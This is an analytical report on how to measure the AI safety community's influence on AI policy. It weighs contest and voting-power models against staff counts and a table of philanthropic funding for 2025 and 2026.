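# Measuring the AI safety community's influence on AI policy, in absolute terms and as a share

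## What is being measured, and whose influence is it?

The AI safety community is a loose network of people and organisations whose main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as a system escaping human control or helping somebody build a biological weapon. It has at most a few thousand members, and a handful of donors supply much of its money. Its members have been trying to shape government policy on these risks since before 2023, when many politicians first took an interest in the subject. They brief ministers, propose rules, help place staff in legislatures and, more recently, spend money on elections. People disagree sharply about how much difference this has made, partly because they count different groups and measure different things about them.

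### Who belongs to it and what they want

The network grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and the rationalists, a circle that formed around online writing about reasoning and AI. The policy writer Anton Leicht writes in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (2025) that very few funders paid for its growth. The main one was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, also contributed for a time. Leicht adds that recruits came through only a few channels, mostly from leading universities in English-speaking countries. A 2023 survey supports him on recruitment. Of its 329 respondents, 25% named a university group among their four main influences and 20% named 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building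 work* (2026). The answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022, so they describe people who were already in the network when governments sought its help better than those who joined later.

Most of the organisations train and recruit. *Building the field of AI safety*, an index of posts on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site, lists research fellowships, student clubs, and national groups in Hungary, Mexico and Zambia. Fewer organisations deal with governments directly. Some of these are research institutes, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Others campaign, such as the Future of Life Institute, which gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023). Leicht complains that too many of them do the same four jobs at once: they relay expert opinion, research policy, brief policymakers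 and address the public.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trains people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helps them find placements of one or two years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* lists Senate offices, congressional committees, the Department of Defense and think tanks such as RAND and Brookings among the hosts. Open Philanthropy was Horizon's first funder, but fellows work for their host offices, and it would be wrong to attribute everything they do there to the funder.

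These groups have made fairly consistent demands, including licences for developers of the most capable models, public institutes to test those models, limits on releasing them openly, secure data centres and tight export controls on chips. A more radical wing, whose best-known group is PauseAI, wants a temporary halt to development. Many specialists reject the premise that AI might kill humanity. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea "preposterous" in an interview that Semafor picked up in 2023.

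### Three places to draw the edge

The narrow boundary includes only organisations devoted to catastrophic AI risk, along with their staff and money. "AI safety community" on its own refers to this group. These organisations are easy to list, and the boundary roughly matches how politicians see the community. Leicht argues that outsiders perceive one bloc, so a misstep by any group harms all the others. His example is SB 1047, the California bill on frontier AI that the governor vetoed in 2024. Some organisations committed heavily to the bill, and when it failed, most of the rest suffered too. The narrow boundary leaves out people who do much the same work at a university, a ministry or a general think tank.

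A company boundary adds the safety staff of AI developers such as Anthropic, and the money that comes from those companies and their employees. There is a good case for including them, since these people often came through the same fellowships, read the same papers and worry about the same outcomes. But they work for firms that sell AI, and some of the community's members see that tie as a problem. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one commenter thought the funders' strategy of working from inside the companies deserved scrutiny. The commenter cited Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development and had written that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public pause advocacy because it could jeopardise their influence. If she is right, a total that includes the companies combines the influence of people who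 work against each other.

The coalition boundary includes everyone who backs the same rules, whatever their reasons. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, counts Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the "unlikely allies". Membership changes from bill to bill, and labour unions that fear for jobs might join on one while parents' groups join on another. This boundary is the best one for predicting whether a bill will pass, but it is a poor measure of what the community itself contributed, because an ally with independent reasons might have backed the bill anyway.

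The choice of whom to count as part of the community matters a good deal, as the months from September 2025 to April 2026 show. In September the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for binding rules, shut down, which reduced the narrow count of advocacy groups by one. In November Kidd was naming Bannon as an ally, which gave the coalition a man with a large audience on the American right. By April a post on the EA Forum was titled "The Anthropic IPO Is Coming. We Aren't Ready for It." A stock-market listing makes it easier for employees to sell their shares and donate the proceeds, so anyone who counts company money would have expected the community's funds to jump. Depending on who is included, the community lost a lobbying group, gained allies or stood to become much richer over those eight months. None of the three is a trend. Kairos, a training organisation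 that clearly falls within the narrow definition, announced in September 2026 that it had raised $50 million, though that money is for "talent infrastructure" and won't pay for lobbyists in the short run.

### From resources to influence

Once the community's boundary is set, we still have to decide what to count. Four things tend to get mixed up, and each leads to the next.

1. Resources are what the community has: staff, money, people in posts. One can state them in absolute terms, or as a share of some total (the denominator), such as all lobbyists who work on AI.
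2. Access is the chance to be heard by people who decide, through a meeting, testimony or a job in their office.
3. Output is what comes of the work on paper: a report, a reply to a government consultation, a draft clause, a citation.
4. Influence is the difference that the community makes to a policy outcome, compared with what would have happened without it.

The last of these is a comparison between two worlds, and for a single decision one can write it as a difference of probabilities:

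influence = P(outcome with the group's effort) − P(outcome without it)

Leverage is the influence gained from one more unit of resources, such as another employee or another million dollars. Suppose that a clause had a 30% chance of becoming law without a campaign, and that a $2 million campaign raised the chance to 36%. The campaign's influence was six percentage points, or an average of three points per million dollars. If another $1 million would have raised the chance only to 37%, the leverage at that stage was one point per million. Average and marginal influence can differ this much when the best opportunities are taken first, and a donor deciding whether to give more needs the marginal figure. In a real case, the 30% would be hard to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign.

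People measure what they can see, which is usually early in the chain of influence. *Yanni Kyriacos's Shortform*, a series of brief forum posts by an advocate, quotes another advocate, Akash, who held some 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. That is a lot of access for one person, but it doesn't show whether any staffer changed a line of a bill. Staffers who agree to such a meeting may also already be worried about AI risk, so the number of meetings may partly reflect existing sympathy. The links in the chain also don't always come in order. Akash's output came before the meetings. From March, while working at the Center for AI Safety, Akash helped write its reply to a consultation on AI accountability by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. Thinking about that reply led to the question of what a licensing regime would look like.

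Kyriacos also describes a single meeting that resulted from one email. The man Kyriacos met promised to write to the minister in charge of AI and ask for an AI safety institute. Kyriacos concludes that advocacy may be the "lowest hanging fruit" in AI safety. That may be true, but the meeting will have led to an institute only if the letter goes out, the minister cares, and the government was not already planning one.

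Job counts have the same weakness. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, reports in its profile *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service, and that the work is highly scalable, so more funding can produce more impact. The retention is a good result for a training scheme, but to judge the claim about impact one would need to know what the fellows changed once they were in post and whom those offices would have hired otherwise. It is uncertain even whether the funding produces useful staff. In a September 2026 EA Forum post asking whether AI safety talent programmes work, Laura Thomas-Walters wrote, "Nobody has run the study that would tell us."

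Testimony from insiders comes closer to showing influence on policy decisions, but does not quite establish it. Jason Matheny, then the head of RAND, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a coming executive action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He was in a position to know who had read the work. But "informed" could mean anything from supplying the decisive argument to being cited in support of a decision officials had already made, and the head of a think tank has reason to describe its influence generously.

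Counts can also understate influence. One well-placed conversation can matter more than a hundred meetings and may not appear in any count. Stopping a bad clause is even harder to see, because the final law contains no evidence of it. So neither a low nor a high number early in the chain proves how much influence a group has.

### Losing its grip, or too powerful?

All this would be a technical matter if people agreed on the rough size of the answer. They don't even agree on the direction.

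One argument within the AI safety community in mid-2023 was that its relative influence was bound to fall and might already be at its peak. Until recently, almost anyone who wanted to work on the risk of an AI takeover had to go through effective altruists and the forums near them. Then, within about three months, two open letters made headlines around the world, the eminent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio publicly warned about the risk, and the British government announced a summit. Governments, journalists and established academics were taking up the issue, and they could do things the community could not, such as pass laws or fund whole institutes. On this view, the community should quickly use some of its influence to help these newcomers while their first ideas were still forming, even if that meant doing less research.

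This was a claim about share of influence among everyone who took AI risk seriously. Its proponents thought the newcomers' arrival was probably good for the world. They conceded that interest might fade and that they might be wrong about how far one group's gain in influence was another's loss. Some sympathetic readers doubted that "guiding" governments had ever been possible and thought the realistic aim was to be one voice among several.

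A few months later, in October 2023, Politico reported almost the opposite worry, which Lazzaro (2023) discussed in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the network would focus Washington's attention on long-term dangers and divert Congress from more immediate rules that would bind tech firms. Many of Politico's sources also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Washington Examiner reported a related objection from Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

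The critics counted the companies as part of the network, and much of their charge depends on that choice. It makes the fellows look like the industry's people inside the legislature rather than the staff of a small cause with an unusual patron. In both cases the evidence is a count of posts, the same kind of number that Founders Pledge offered donors as a mark of success. The count shows that the network had access. That is enough for the conflict-of-interest objection, since a conflict exists whether or not anyone acts on it, but the fear that Congress was being diverted needs more evidence. Lazzaro also reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022. A dozen or so salaries are minor by comparison, unless a post in the right office gives far more leverage than a hired lobbyist does.

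By 2025 the worry inside the community had become more specific. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, argues that the community's early successes came from shaping politicians' first encounters with AI. In 2023 politicians knew they understood little about AI and good explanations were scarce, so whoever supplied one could attach a warning and a policy proposal to it. Leicht credits this approach with the founding of the British AI Safety Institute, after Rishi Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent advocates. Politicians then learned more about AI and came to overestimate their understanding of it, so demand for neutral briefings disappeared. Experts also stopped looking neutral. In 2023 an advocate could talk to a conservative about national security and to a liberal about reining in big tech, and neither had heard the pitch before. By 2025 people associated AI safety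 with Biden-era regulation, and an aide could find out in one search which side an expert had taken over SB 1047.

Leicht says that without the information advantage, the community needs political leverage. By this he means pressure that politicians feel, which is a broader idea than influence per dollar. He finds no such leverage in public opinion, the parties or quiet bipartisan lawmaking. Safety rules poll well, but voters don't rank them among their priorities, while opponents can appeal to growth and to competition with China. Neither party has adopted the community's platform, which is close enough to the Democrats to attract Republican retaliation but too marginal for Democrats to fight for. Quiet bipartisan lawmaking works for measures that need little money or political capital, and Leicht thinks many of the community's demands need a lot, especially political capital.

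The strongest part of Leicht's argument is his explanation of why a method that worked in 2023 would stop working, since it accounts for how staff and money could grow while each briefing achieved less. His claim that the AI safety community is politically weak depends more on conditions when he wrote. He points to the muted response from Democrats after Vice President Vance disavowed "safety" as the theme of the AI summits in Paris in February 2025, which suggests that the cause had few committed defenders in office. He allows that a large accident or a serious misuse of AI could shift the politics back, though he would not build a strategy on waiting for one.

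## When does a falling share mean falling influence?

The 2023 forecast that the AI safety community's influence would fade was based on the fact that many more people were beginning to work on AI policy. These newcomers were likely to reduce the community's share of the field. Whether they also reduced its influence depends on what they want and how officials make decisions. A group whose share of resources falls from 10% to 3% can end up with either less influence or more, depending on these conditions.

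### What makes a share rise or fall

Let r stand for the community's resources and R for everyone else's, both in the same unit, such as full-time staff. The community's share is

s = r / (r + R)

Dividing top and bottom by r gives s = 1 / (1 + R/r), so the share depends only on the ratio of R to r. If r doubles while R triples, that ratio goes up and the share goes down. The share rises only when r grows faster than R in percentage terms, however many people the community hires. Written as a rate of change over time, this is

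ds/dt = s(1 − s) × (growth rate of r − growth rate of R)

A community that grows ten percentage points a year more slowly than everyone else loses about 0.9 points of share a year if its share is 10%, but only about 0.1 points if its share is 1%, a change most counts would miss.

R is harder to pin down. It could be all the lobbyists who deal with AI, or all the money that AI companies spend on politics. The next section compares real totals of this kind. But we can't infer influence from even an exact share without some account of how resources affect decisions.

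### The contest model

Economists treat lobbying, lawsuits and election campaigns as contests, in which each side's effort raises its own chance of winning and lowers everybody else's. The most common formula comes from Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study competition for government favours:

p = r^g / (r^g + R^g)

Here p is the community's chance of getting its way, and the exponent g measures how strongly resources decide the outcome. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, shows that the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference as g approaches zero, and that the bigger spender wins for certain as g grows without limit. *The theory of contests*, by Corchón, gives p another reading that suits legislation better, since bills often end in compromise. Two lobbies want opposite ends of a policy scale from 0 to 1, and p is the policy that results.

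When g = 1, the formula reduces to r / (r + R), which is the share of resources. Anyone who treats 3% of the resources as 3% of the influence is assuming g = 1, usually without noticing.

The formula also gives the community's leverage, the gain from one more unit of resources. With g = 1, hold R fixed and differentiate p with respect to r:

dp/dr = [(r + R) − r] / (r + R)² = R / (r + R)²

Leverage equals (1 − s) / (r + R). For a small community, 1 − s is close to one, so leverage is roughly one divided by all the resources in the contest. If both sides double their resources, the share and the chance of winning stay the same, but each unit has half the effect. Leverage can therefore keep falling while the share stays constant.

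An invented example gives a feel for the sizes. A community starts with 1 unit of resources against 9 for everyone else, and some years later it has 3 units against 97. Its resources have tripled, but the others have grown almost elevenfold, so its share has dropped from 10% to 3%. Leverage was 9/100, or 9 percentage points per unit, and is now 97/10,000, or 0.97 points. That is about a ninefold fall. (Both figures are rates at the starting point. A whole extra unit would have added 8.2 points in the early period, because returns diminish along the way.)

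How bad this is for the community depends heavily on g. With the same invented resources:

| Exponent g | Chance of winning, 1 against 9 | Chance of winning, 3 against 97 | Fall in leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 15% | about 4-fold |
| 1 | 10% | 3% | about 9-fold |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.1% | about 38-fold |

If money has little effect on outcomes (g = 0.5), the community does much better than its share suggests and loses less when others arrive. If money has a large effect, the community's chances were already poor before others arrived.

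The formula is open to question. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that success may depend on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio. In the invented example, the ratio has worsened from 1:9 to about 1:32, while the gap has widened from 8 units to 94, which looks far worse. Corchón objects that formulas based on differences can give different odds depending on whether resources are counted in dollars or cents. The ratio formula doesn't have that problem, which is a reason to start with it, but this doesn't prove that legislatures work that way.

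### When the stakes grow too

A smaller share can matter more if the stakes grow. Suppose that over the same period AI systems become so much more capable that a good rule prevents twenty times as much harm. Share times stakes then rises sixfold, from 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 to 0.03 × 20 = 0.60. The value of one more unit also rises, from 0.09 to 0.0097 × 20 = 0.194.

In this example, the community's expected effect on the world has risen, even though its influence has still fallen if influence means how much it changes the probability of an outcome. Two people could therefore accept every number here, and one would conclude that the community is losing influence while the other would conclude that this is the best time ever to fund it.

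Higher stakes also attract spending, so a calculation that raises the stakes should not hold R fixed. Corchón works out how much rivals will spend when each weighs the cost against the prize. Two equal rivals with g = 1 each spend a quarter of what the prize is worth. If the stakes rise twentyfold, so does spending on both sides, and the last dollar is still worth exactly a dollar. In the invented example, the others grew only elevenfold and the community threefold, which is why an extra unit became worth more than twice as much. A group funded by donations may well lag like this, because its budget depends on what donors are willing to give, however much a win would be worth.

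### Average and marginal influence

In the contest model a community with no resources has no chance at all, so the whole of p counts as its influence. Divide p by r and you get the average influence per unit. Marginal influence, which is what leverage measures, follows from it:

marginal influence = g(1 − p) × average influence

The marginal figure is below the average whenever g is 1 or less, though for a small community with g = 1 the gap hardly matters. In the later period of the example, the average is 1 point per unit and the marginal figure is 0.97. With g = 0.5, the average is 5 points per unit and the marginal figure is 2.1, so a charity adviser who divides past achievements by past spending would overstate the effect of a donor's next gift by more than a factor of two. With g = 2, the adviser would understate it. At 1 unit against 9, the average is 1.2 points per unit and the marginal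 figure is about 2.4.

The model is simpler than real politics, where a clause can have a decent chance of passing without the community's help, like the 30% in the earlier example of a $2 million campaign. In such cases, crediting the community with all of p overstates its influence.

The critics in Politico who feared that one network was diverting Congress were worried about total influence, the 10% or 3%. In a crowded field, that total can impress a donor even when another million in funding would add very little to it.

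### Neglectedness

Effective altruists use the idea of neglectedness to reason about marginal influence. A problem is neglected when few people or dollars go towards solving it, and extra resources should then do more. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* argues that people take the best opportunities first, so each new arrival finds a worse one. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, for example, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor probably has better options. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. If so, when a field grows tenfold, the next dollar has a tenth of the effect it would have had before.

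A forum post titled *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* writes the framework as a product of three ratios:

- importance = good done / share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

When scale, tractability and neglectedness are multiplied together, everything cancels except good done per extra dollar. This holds whether or not returns diminish, so the formula is no evidence that they do. RandomEA made a similar complaint in an April 2020 comment on *A cause can be too neglected*, noting that 80,000 Hours justifies the neglectedness factor by diminishing returns, though its framework doesn't account for them. The formula implies diminishing returns only if tractability stays about the same as a field grows.

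Low spending is also a weak sign of opportunity when other funders are well informed and share your values, because they will already have put their money where it does the most good and may have had a reason to leave the rest alone. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, saying that a problem should count as promisingly neglected only if others neglect it for bad reasons. It also warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one. "Frontier AI licensing in one state legislature" will always look more neglected than "AI policy". Counts of the field can also miss indirect effort, the work of people who help with a problem while aiming at something else. A civil servant who writes security rules for data centres may do a lot for AI safety without being counted.

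The neglectedness argument resembles the contest result that leverage is about one divided by the total, but the two totals count different people. Neglectedness counts the people working on the problem, who are broadly on the same side, while most of the total in a contest may be opponents. Allies reduce the value of the next dollar by taking the good opportunities, and opponents reduce it by fighting back.

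The contest model also contradicts the rule that less crowded issues offer more leverage. If the community has 1 unit of its own, its leverage peaks at 0.25 when opponents also have 1 unit, and falls to 0.09 when they have 9. Leverage is also low, at 0.08, when opponents have only 0.1 units, because the community is already winning.

### Thresholds and inertia

Some work can only be done by a group above a certain size. Suppose that drafting a bill takes all three of a lawyer, a technical specialist and somebody who knows how the legislature works. In the invented example, the community had 1 unit when its share was 10%, and it could draft nothing. At 3% it has 3 units and can give a legislator a finished text. Its influence on this one task has risen from zero, even though its share has fallen by more than two-thirds.

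A commenter on *A cause can be too neglected*, a post about new causes in animal welfare, argues that a small investment may achieve little because it goes on set-up costs, while a larger one gets past them. A group spread over many causes may never get past these costs in any of them. *concave and convex altruism*, another forum post, says that effective altruism's simpler rules, such as giving wherever the next dollar does the most good, break down when returns increase. 80,000 Hours thinks returns may increase at very small scales, but that this is more common within single organisations than across a whole field.

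Leicht complained that too many AI safety groups do the same four jobs at once. Suppose drafting a bill takes three units of resources and three groups have one unit each. If each group tries to do everything, the community has enough resources in total but still can't draft the bill. Once a good team exists, a second one adds much less. A finished draft also only lets the community compete with the companies, which can hire lawyers too.

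Legislatures have a threshold of another kind, because most of the time nothing passes. Jia and colleagues give a version of the contest in which nobody may win:

p = r / (c + r + R)

The constant c stands for inertia, such as a full legislative calendar or a general reluctance to regulate. In the invented example with c = 50, the community's chance rose from 1/60, or 1.7%, to 3/150, or 2%, although its share fell from 10% to 3%. Its chance rises for any c above 35. Much of the newcomers' gain came from a drop in the chance that nothing would happen. The community's leverage still fell, from about 1.6 percentage points per unit to 0.65. However, a stalemate gives an opponent that wants no law what it wants, so that opponent's odds were excellent from the beginning.

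### Information that few others have

Leicht put the community's early successes down to an information advantage. Jia and colleagues' formulas allow for such an edge through a multiplier:

p = ar / (ar + R)

Suppose the community starts with 1 unit against 9, and each of its units counts for nine of the others' because only its people understand the subject. Then a = 9 and its chance is 9/18, or 50%. Later it has 10 units against 90, but everybody has learned the subject, so a = 1 and its chance is 10%. Its influence fell fivefold even though its share was 10% at both dates.

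The edge disappears because the official would now hear the same thing from somebody else. Suppose each informed adviser has a 30% chance of getting a point across to the official, independently of the rest. If the community is the only informed adviser, it adds 30 percentage points to the chance that the official understands. Once ten others are informed, the official has a 97% chance of understanding anyway, and the community adds less than one point. In this case the edge depends on how many other advisers are informed, so a thousand new lobbyists who know nothing about AI would not reduce it.

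Suppose instead that the official weighs what each side submits, as a judge would. Jia and colleagues describe a model in which the chance of winning is a starting value, plus a term for your evidence, minus a term for your opponent's. Because the two terms are separate, more evidence from the other side lowers your chance of winning but doesn't change how much your next piece of evidence adds. A community that produces good new research could therefore lose more often and still gain as much from each study as before. This requires officials to read the studies, and an office with a dozen briefings a day may not.

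### Newcomers who are allies

R so far includes everyone outside the community, as if they all opposed it. Suppose that 30 of the 97 outside units want the same rule as the community. Together they hold 33 of 100 units, and with g = 1 they have a 33% chance of getting the rule. If the community had no allies in the early period, the share held by the side that wants the rule has risen from 10% to 33%, while the community's own share has fallen to 3%.

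The rule benefits, but the 33% should not all be credited to the community. Without the community, its allies would have 30 units out of 97, a 31% chance, so its presence adds about 2 points. An extra unit from the community also has less effect, adding 0.67 points against 67 units of opposition, compared with 0.97 when the community fought alone against 97. A later section discusses how to divide the credit for a joint win.

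Some newcomers are neither allies nor opponents. If 40 of the 97 units are lobbying for tax breaks on data centres, they arguably don't belong in the total. The ratio formula supports leaving them out because, as Jia and colleagues explain, it makes the odds between any two parties depend only on those two. Corchón doubts that this always holds and gives the example of a league with three teams. Team 1 always does better than Team 2 when they meet, but half the time Team 3 beats Team 1 and Team 2 takes the title. Without Team 3, Team 1 would win every year. A newcomer to politics can likewise affect a fight it has no interest in. A campaign over children's use of chatbots might keep the companies' lobbyists so busy that they neglect a bill on testing, or it might take up the committee time that the bill needed.

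### Small blocs with deciding votes

Suppose three parties in a parliament have 49, 48 and 3 votes, and a bill needs 51. No party can pass it alone but any two can pass it together, so the party with 3 votes has the same voting power as the party with 49. If the split changes to 52, 45 and 3, the largest party can pass any bill alone and the smallest has no power, though its share of the votes is still 3%. *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011) gives an example where the parties have 50, 49 and 1 votes and need 51. The party with 1 vote is as powerful as the party with 49, because either can form a majority with the largest party but they can't form one together.

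Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, describe a standard way to measure this, due to Lionel Penrose. Assume that every member votes yes or no at random, and count how often one member could reverse the result by switching sides. Their figures for the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union include a real case of a falling share with rising power:

| Year | Luxembourg's votes | Share of votes | Chance that its vote decides |
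|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 1 of 17 | 5.9% | 0% |
| 1973 | 2 of 58 | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 1981 | 2 of 63 | 3.2% | 5.1% |

In 1958 Luxembourg had one vote, the other five members had 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, and a proposal needed 12 to pass. The others' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never total 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. It was still on the winning side in half of all possible votes, but only by luck. Felsenthal and Machover attribute its later gains in influence mostly to the members' blunders in allocating votes.

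Conversely, when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, Ireland's chance of casting the deciding vote fell slightly, from 5.08% to 4.98%, but its share of all the members' voting power rose from 4.1% to 4.6%, because most other members lost more.

The AI safety community has no votes in any parliament. The nearest equivalent would be a few legislators who care about AI risk. Their power would change with the balance between the larger parties, and counts of staff or donations could not show this. Penrose's measure also leaves out preferences and diplomacy, as Felsenthal and Machover stress. A bloc has bargaining power only if the larger parties believe it might vote either way. If everybody knows three legislators will side with the Democrats on nearly everything, neither party has much reason to offer them anything on AI.

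### Telling the models apart

Each model implies a pattern that somebody could look for in the records of a particular decision.

| Model | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Ratio contest | Across similar bills, success drops as opponents spend more and holds steady where both sides' spending grows in proportion |
| Officials who weigh evidence | A new study changes the text by about as much whether opponents spent a lot or a little |
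| Threshold | No usable drafts until a team reaches a certain size, then several, introduced by legislators who had no other draft |
| Scarce information | An official's position moves after the first informed briefing and hardly at all after later ones |
| Allies | Support for the bill jumps or collapses when an ally joins or leaves, while the community's own effort stays the same |
| Pivotal votes | The bill passes or fails by no more votes than the bloc has, and its members were undecided beforehand |

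More than one of these can apply to the same law. A threshold may decide whether a bill exists, scarce information may persuade its first sponsor, and the fight over amendments may be an ordinary contest of money and lobbyists. The final stage can be different again. One person, California's governor, decided to veto SB 1047 in 2024, so the vote margins in the legislature are weak evidence of why it failed. More useful evidence would be the order in which people reached the governor's office, and whether anything in the veto message came from an argument that only one side had made.

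The contest model is the hardest to check, because lobbyists choose which bills to fight. Companies will spend most on opposing bills that look likely to pass, so high spending by opponents may go together with a high rate of passage even if the lobbying reduces a bill's chances. Jia and colleagues list this kind of problem, which economists call endogeneity, among the main difficulties in estimating contest formulas. A better test needs a change in resources unrelated to the bill. The collapse of FTX in 2022 was one, since it removed a large donor for reasons unrelated to AI policy. According to Leicht, the community's greatest successes came in the following year, which fits scarce information better than a contest decided by money. This is weak evidence, because public interest in AI also surged in 2023 and could have hidden the effect of the lost money.

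## How large are the community's staff and funding, and compared with what?

The models in the last section used invented figures for the community's resources and everyone else's. Real figures exist, but people collected them for other purposes, such as helping job-seekers find employers, tracking investment in AI or warning about corporate lobbying. They range from careful counts to guesses. The community's share can appear to be growing or shrinking, depending on the years chosen and the total it is measured against.

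### Staff

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* contains the most detailed public count. In 2022, he had estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time workers count as one) did technical research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and another 100 did non-technical work, such as policy, forecasting and advocacy. His 2025 figures were about 600 and 500. By these estimates, the community grew from 400 FTEs to 1,100 in three years, and the non-technical part, which does most of the policy work, grew fivefold.

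For each organisation on his list, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made an intuitive guess at its FTEs. His technical list has 70 organisations, and those still active in 2025 had 604 FTEs in total. His table of non-technical organisations has 45 entries with 489 FTEs, close to the 500 in his text.

Several readers thought McAleese had missed a lot of people. A researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI argued that the method counts staff at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations and leaves out academics who do the same work under another name. He put his own centre at about 18 technical FTEs, where the list had 10. Others were surprised that the list had only 40 for Anthropic and 30 for Google DeepMind. McAleese accepted that he might be undercounting the companies, partly because many of their employees work on safety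 some of the time. The list also overcounts in places. It gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was specifically about governing very advanced AI.

One commenter pointed out that McAleese's estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50, when he made it in 2022, to more than 100 in 2025. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been around for years, the true current number is probably also 50% to 100% higher than his count. That would put technical staff at roughly 900 to 1,200.

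McAleese pointed out that he had also changed his model. The old one assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily. The new one gives each organisation its present size for every year since its founding, so DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in every year since 2010. This overstates staff numbers in the early years, so his estimated growth rates of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff are probably too low.

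The fivefold rise has the opposite problem, because it compares two lists that McAleese drew up three years apart. The 2025 table allows a rough check. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of its 489 non-technical FTEs. If they had been the same size in 2022, the non-technical field would have grown only 1.7-fold since then. They were presumably smaller, so 294 is too high an estimate for 2022, but McAleese's total of 100 for the whole non-technical field that year looks too low. Five of these organisations (the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Leverhulme Centre, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute) have 115 FTEs between them in the 2025 table. Either these five grew very quickly or the 2022 count left some of them out, and the second seems likelier.

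Governments did much of the hiring. Of the 195 non-technical FTEs at organisations founded since 2022, 85 work at the European AI Office, the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Whether to count them depends on how one defines the community. Leicht credited the community with helping to bring about the British institute. If he is right, its staff are partly a result of the community's influence, and adding them to the community's resources counts the same success twice.

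Scattered reports suggest that staff numbers rose quickly in 2026. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, grew from 6 employees to 20 in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). McAleese put Open Philanthropy at 15 full-time equivalents in 2025. Manifund counts 43 people on the AI teams of its successor, Coefficient Giving, and estimates 75 including a share of support staff. These groups are among the best funded, so their growth is weak evidence of how fast a typical group is growing.

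### Philanthropic money

Manifund, a platform through which donors fund projects, keeps a running digest of who pays for AI safety work. The table below gives figures from the 1 November 2026 edition, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own announcement |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate, from grants of over $130M that it was finalising in June |
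| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | "Up to" $100M, on its grants page |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | A job advert, which said it had already raised over $60M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of its first round |
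| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Projected from the first ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 | One year's part of a €50M pledge |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Projected from the first ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Estimate |
| **Sum of the column** | **566** | **1,852** | |

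Coefficient Giving gave 72% of the 2025 total and accounts for 54% of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and he offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors fund projects together. Coefficient has begun to bring in donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, and in 2025 it directed over $200 million from them across all its causes, which include global health and animal welfare, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

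Some of the money is counted twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient granted BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, for example, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. The old Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Manifund doesn't think the double counting changes the overall picture much, and removing all of Lightcone's $45 million would reduce the 2026 total by only 2%.

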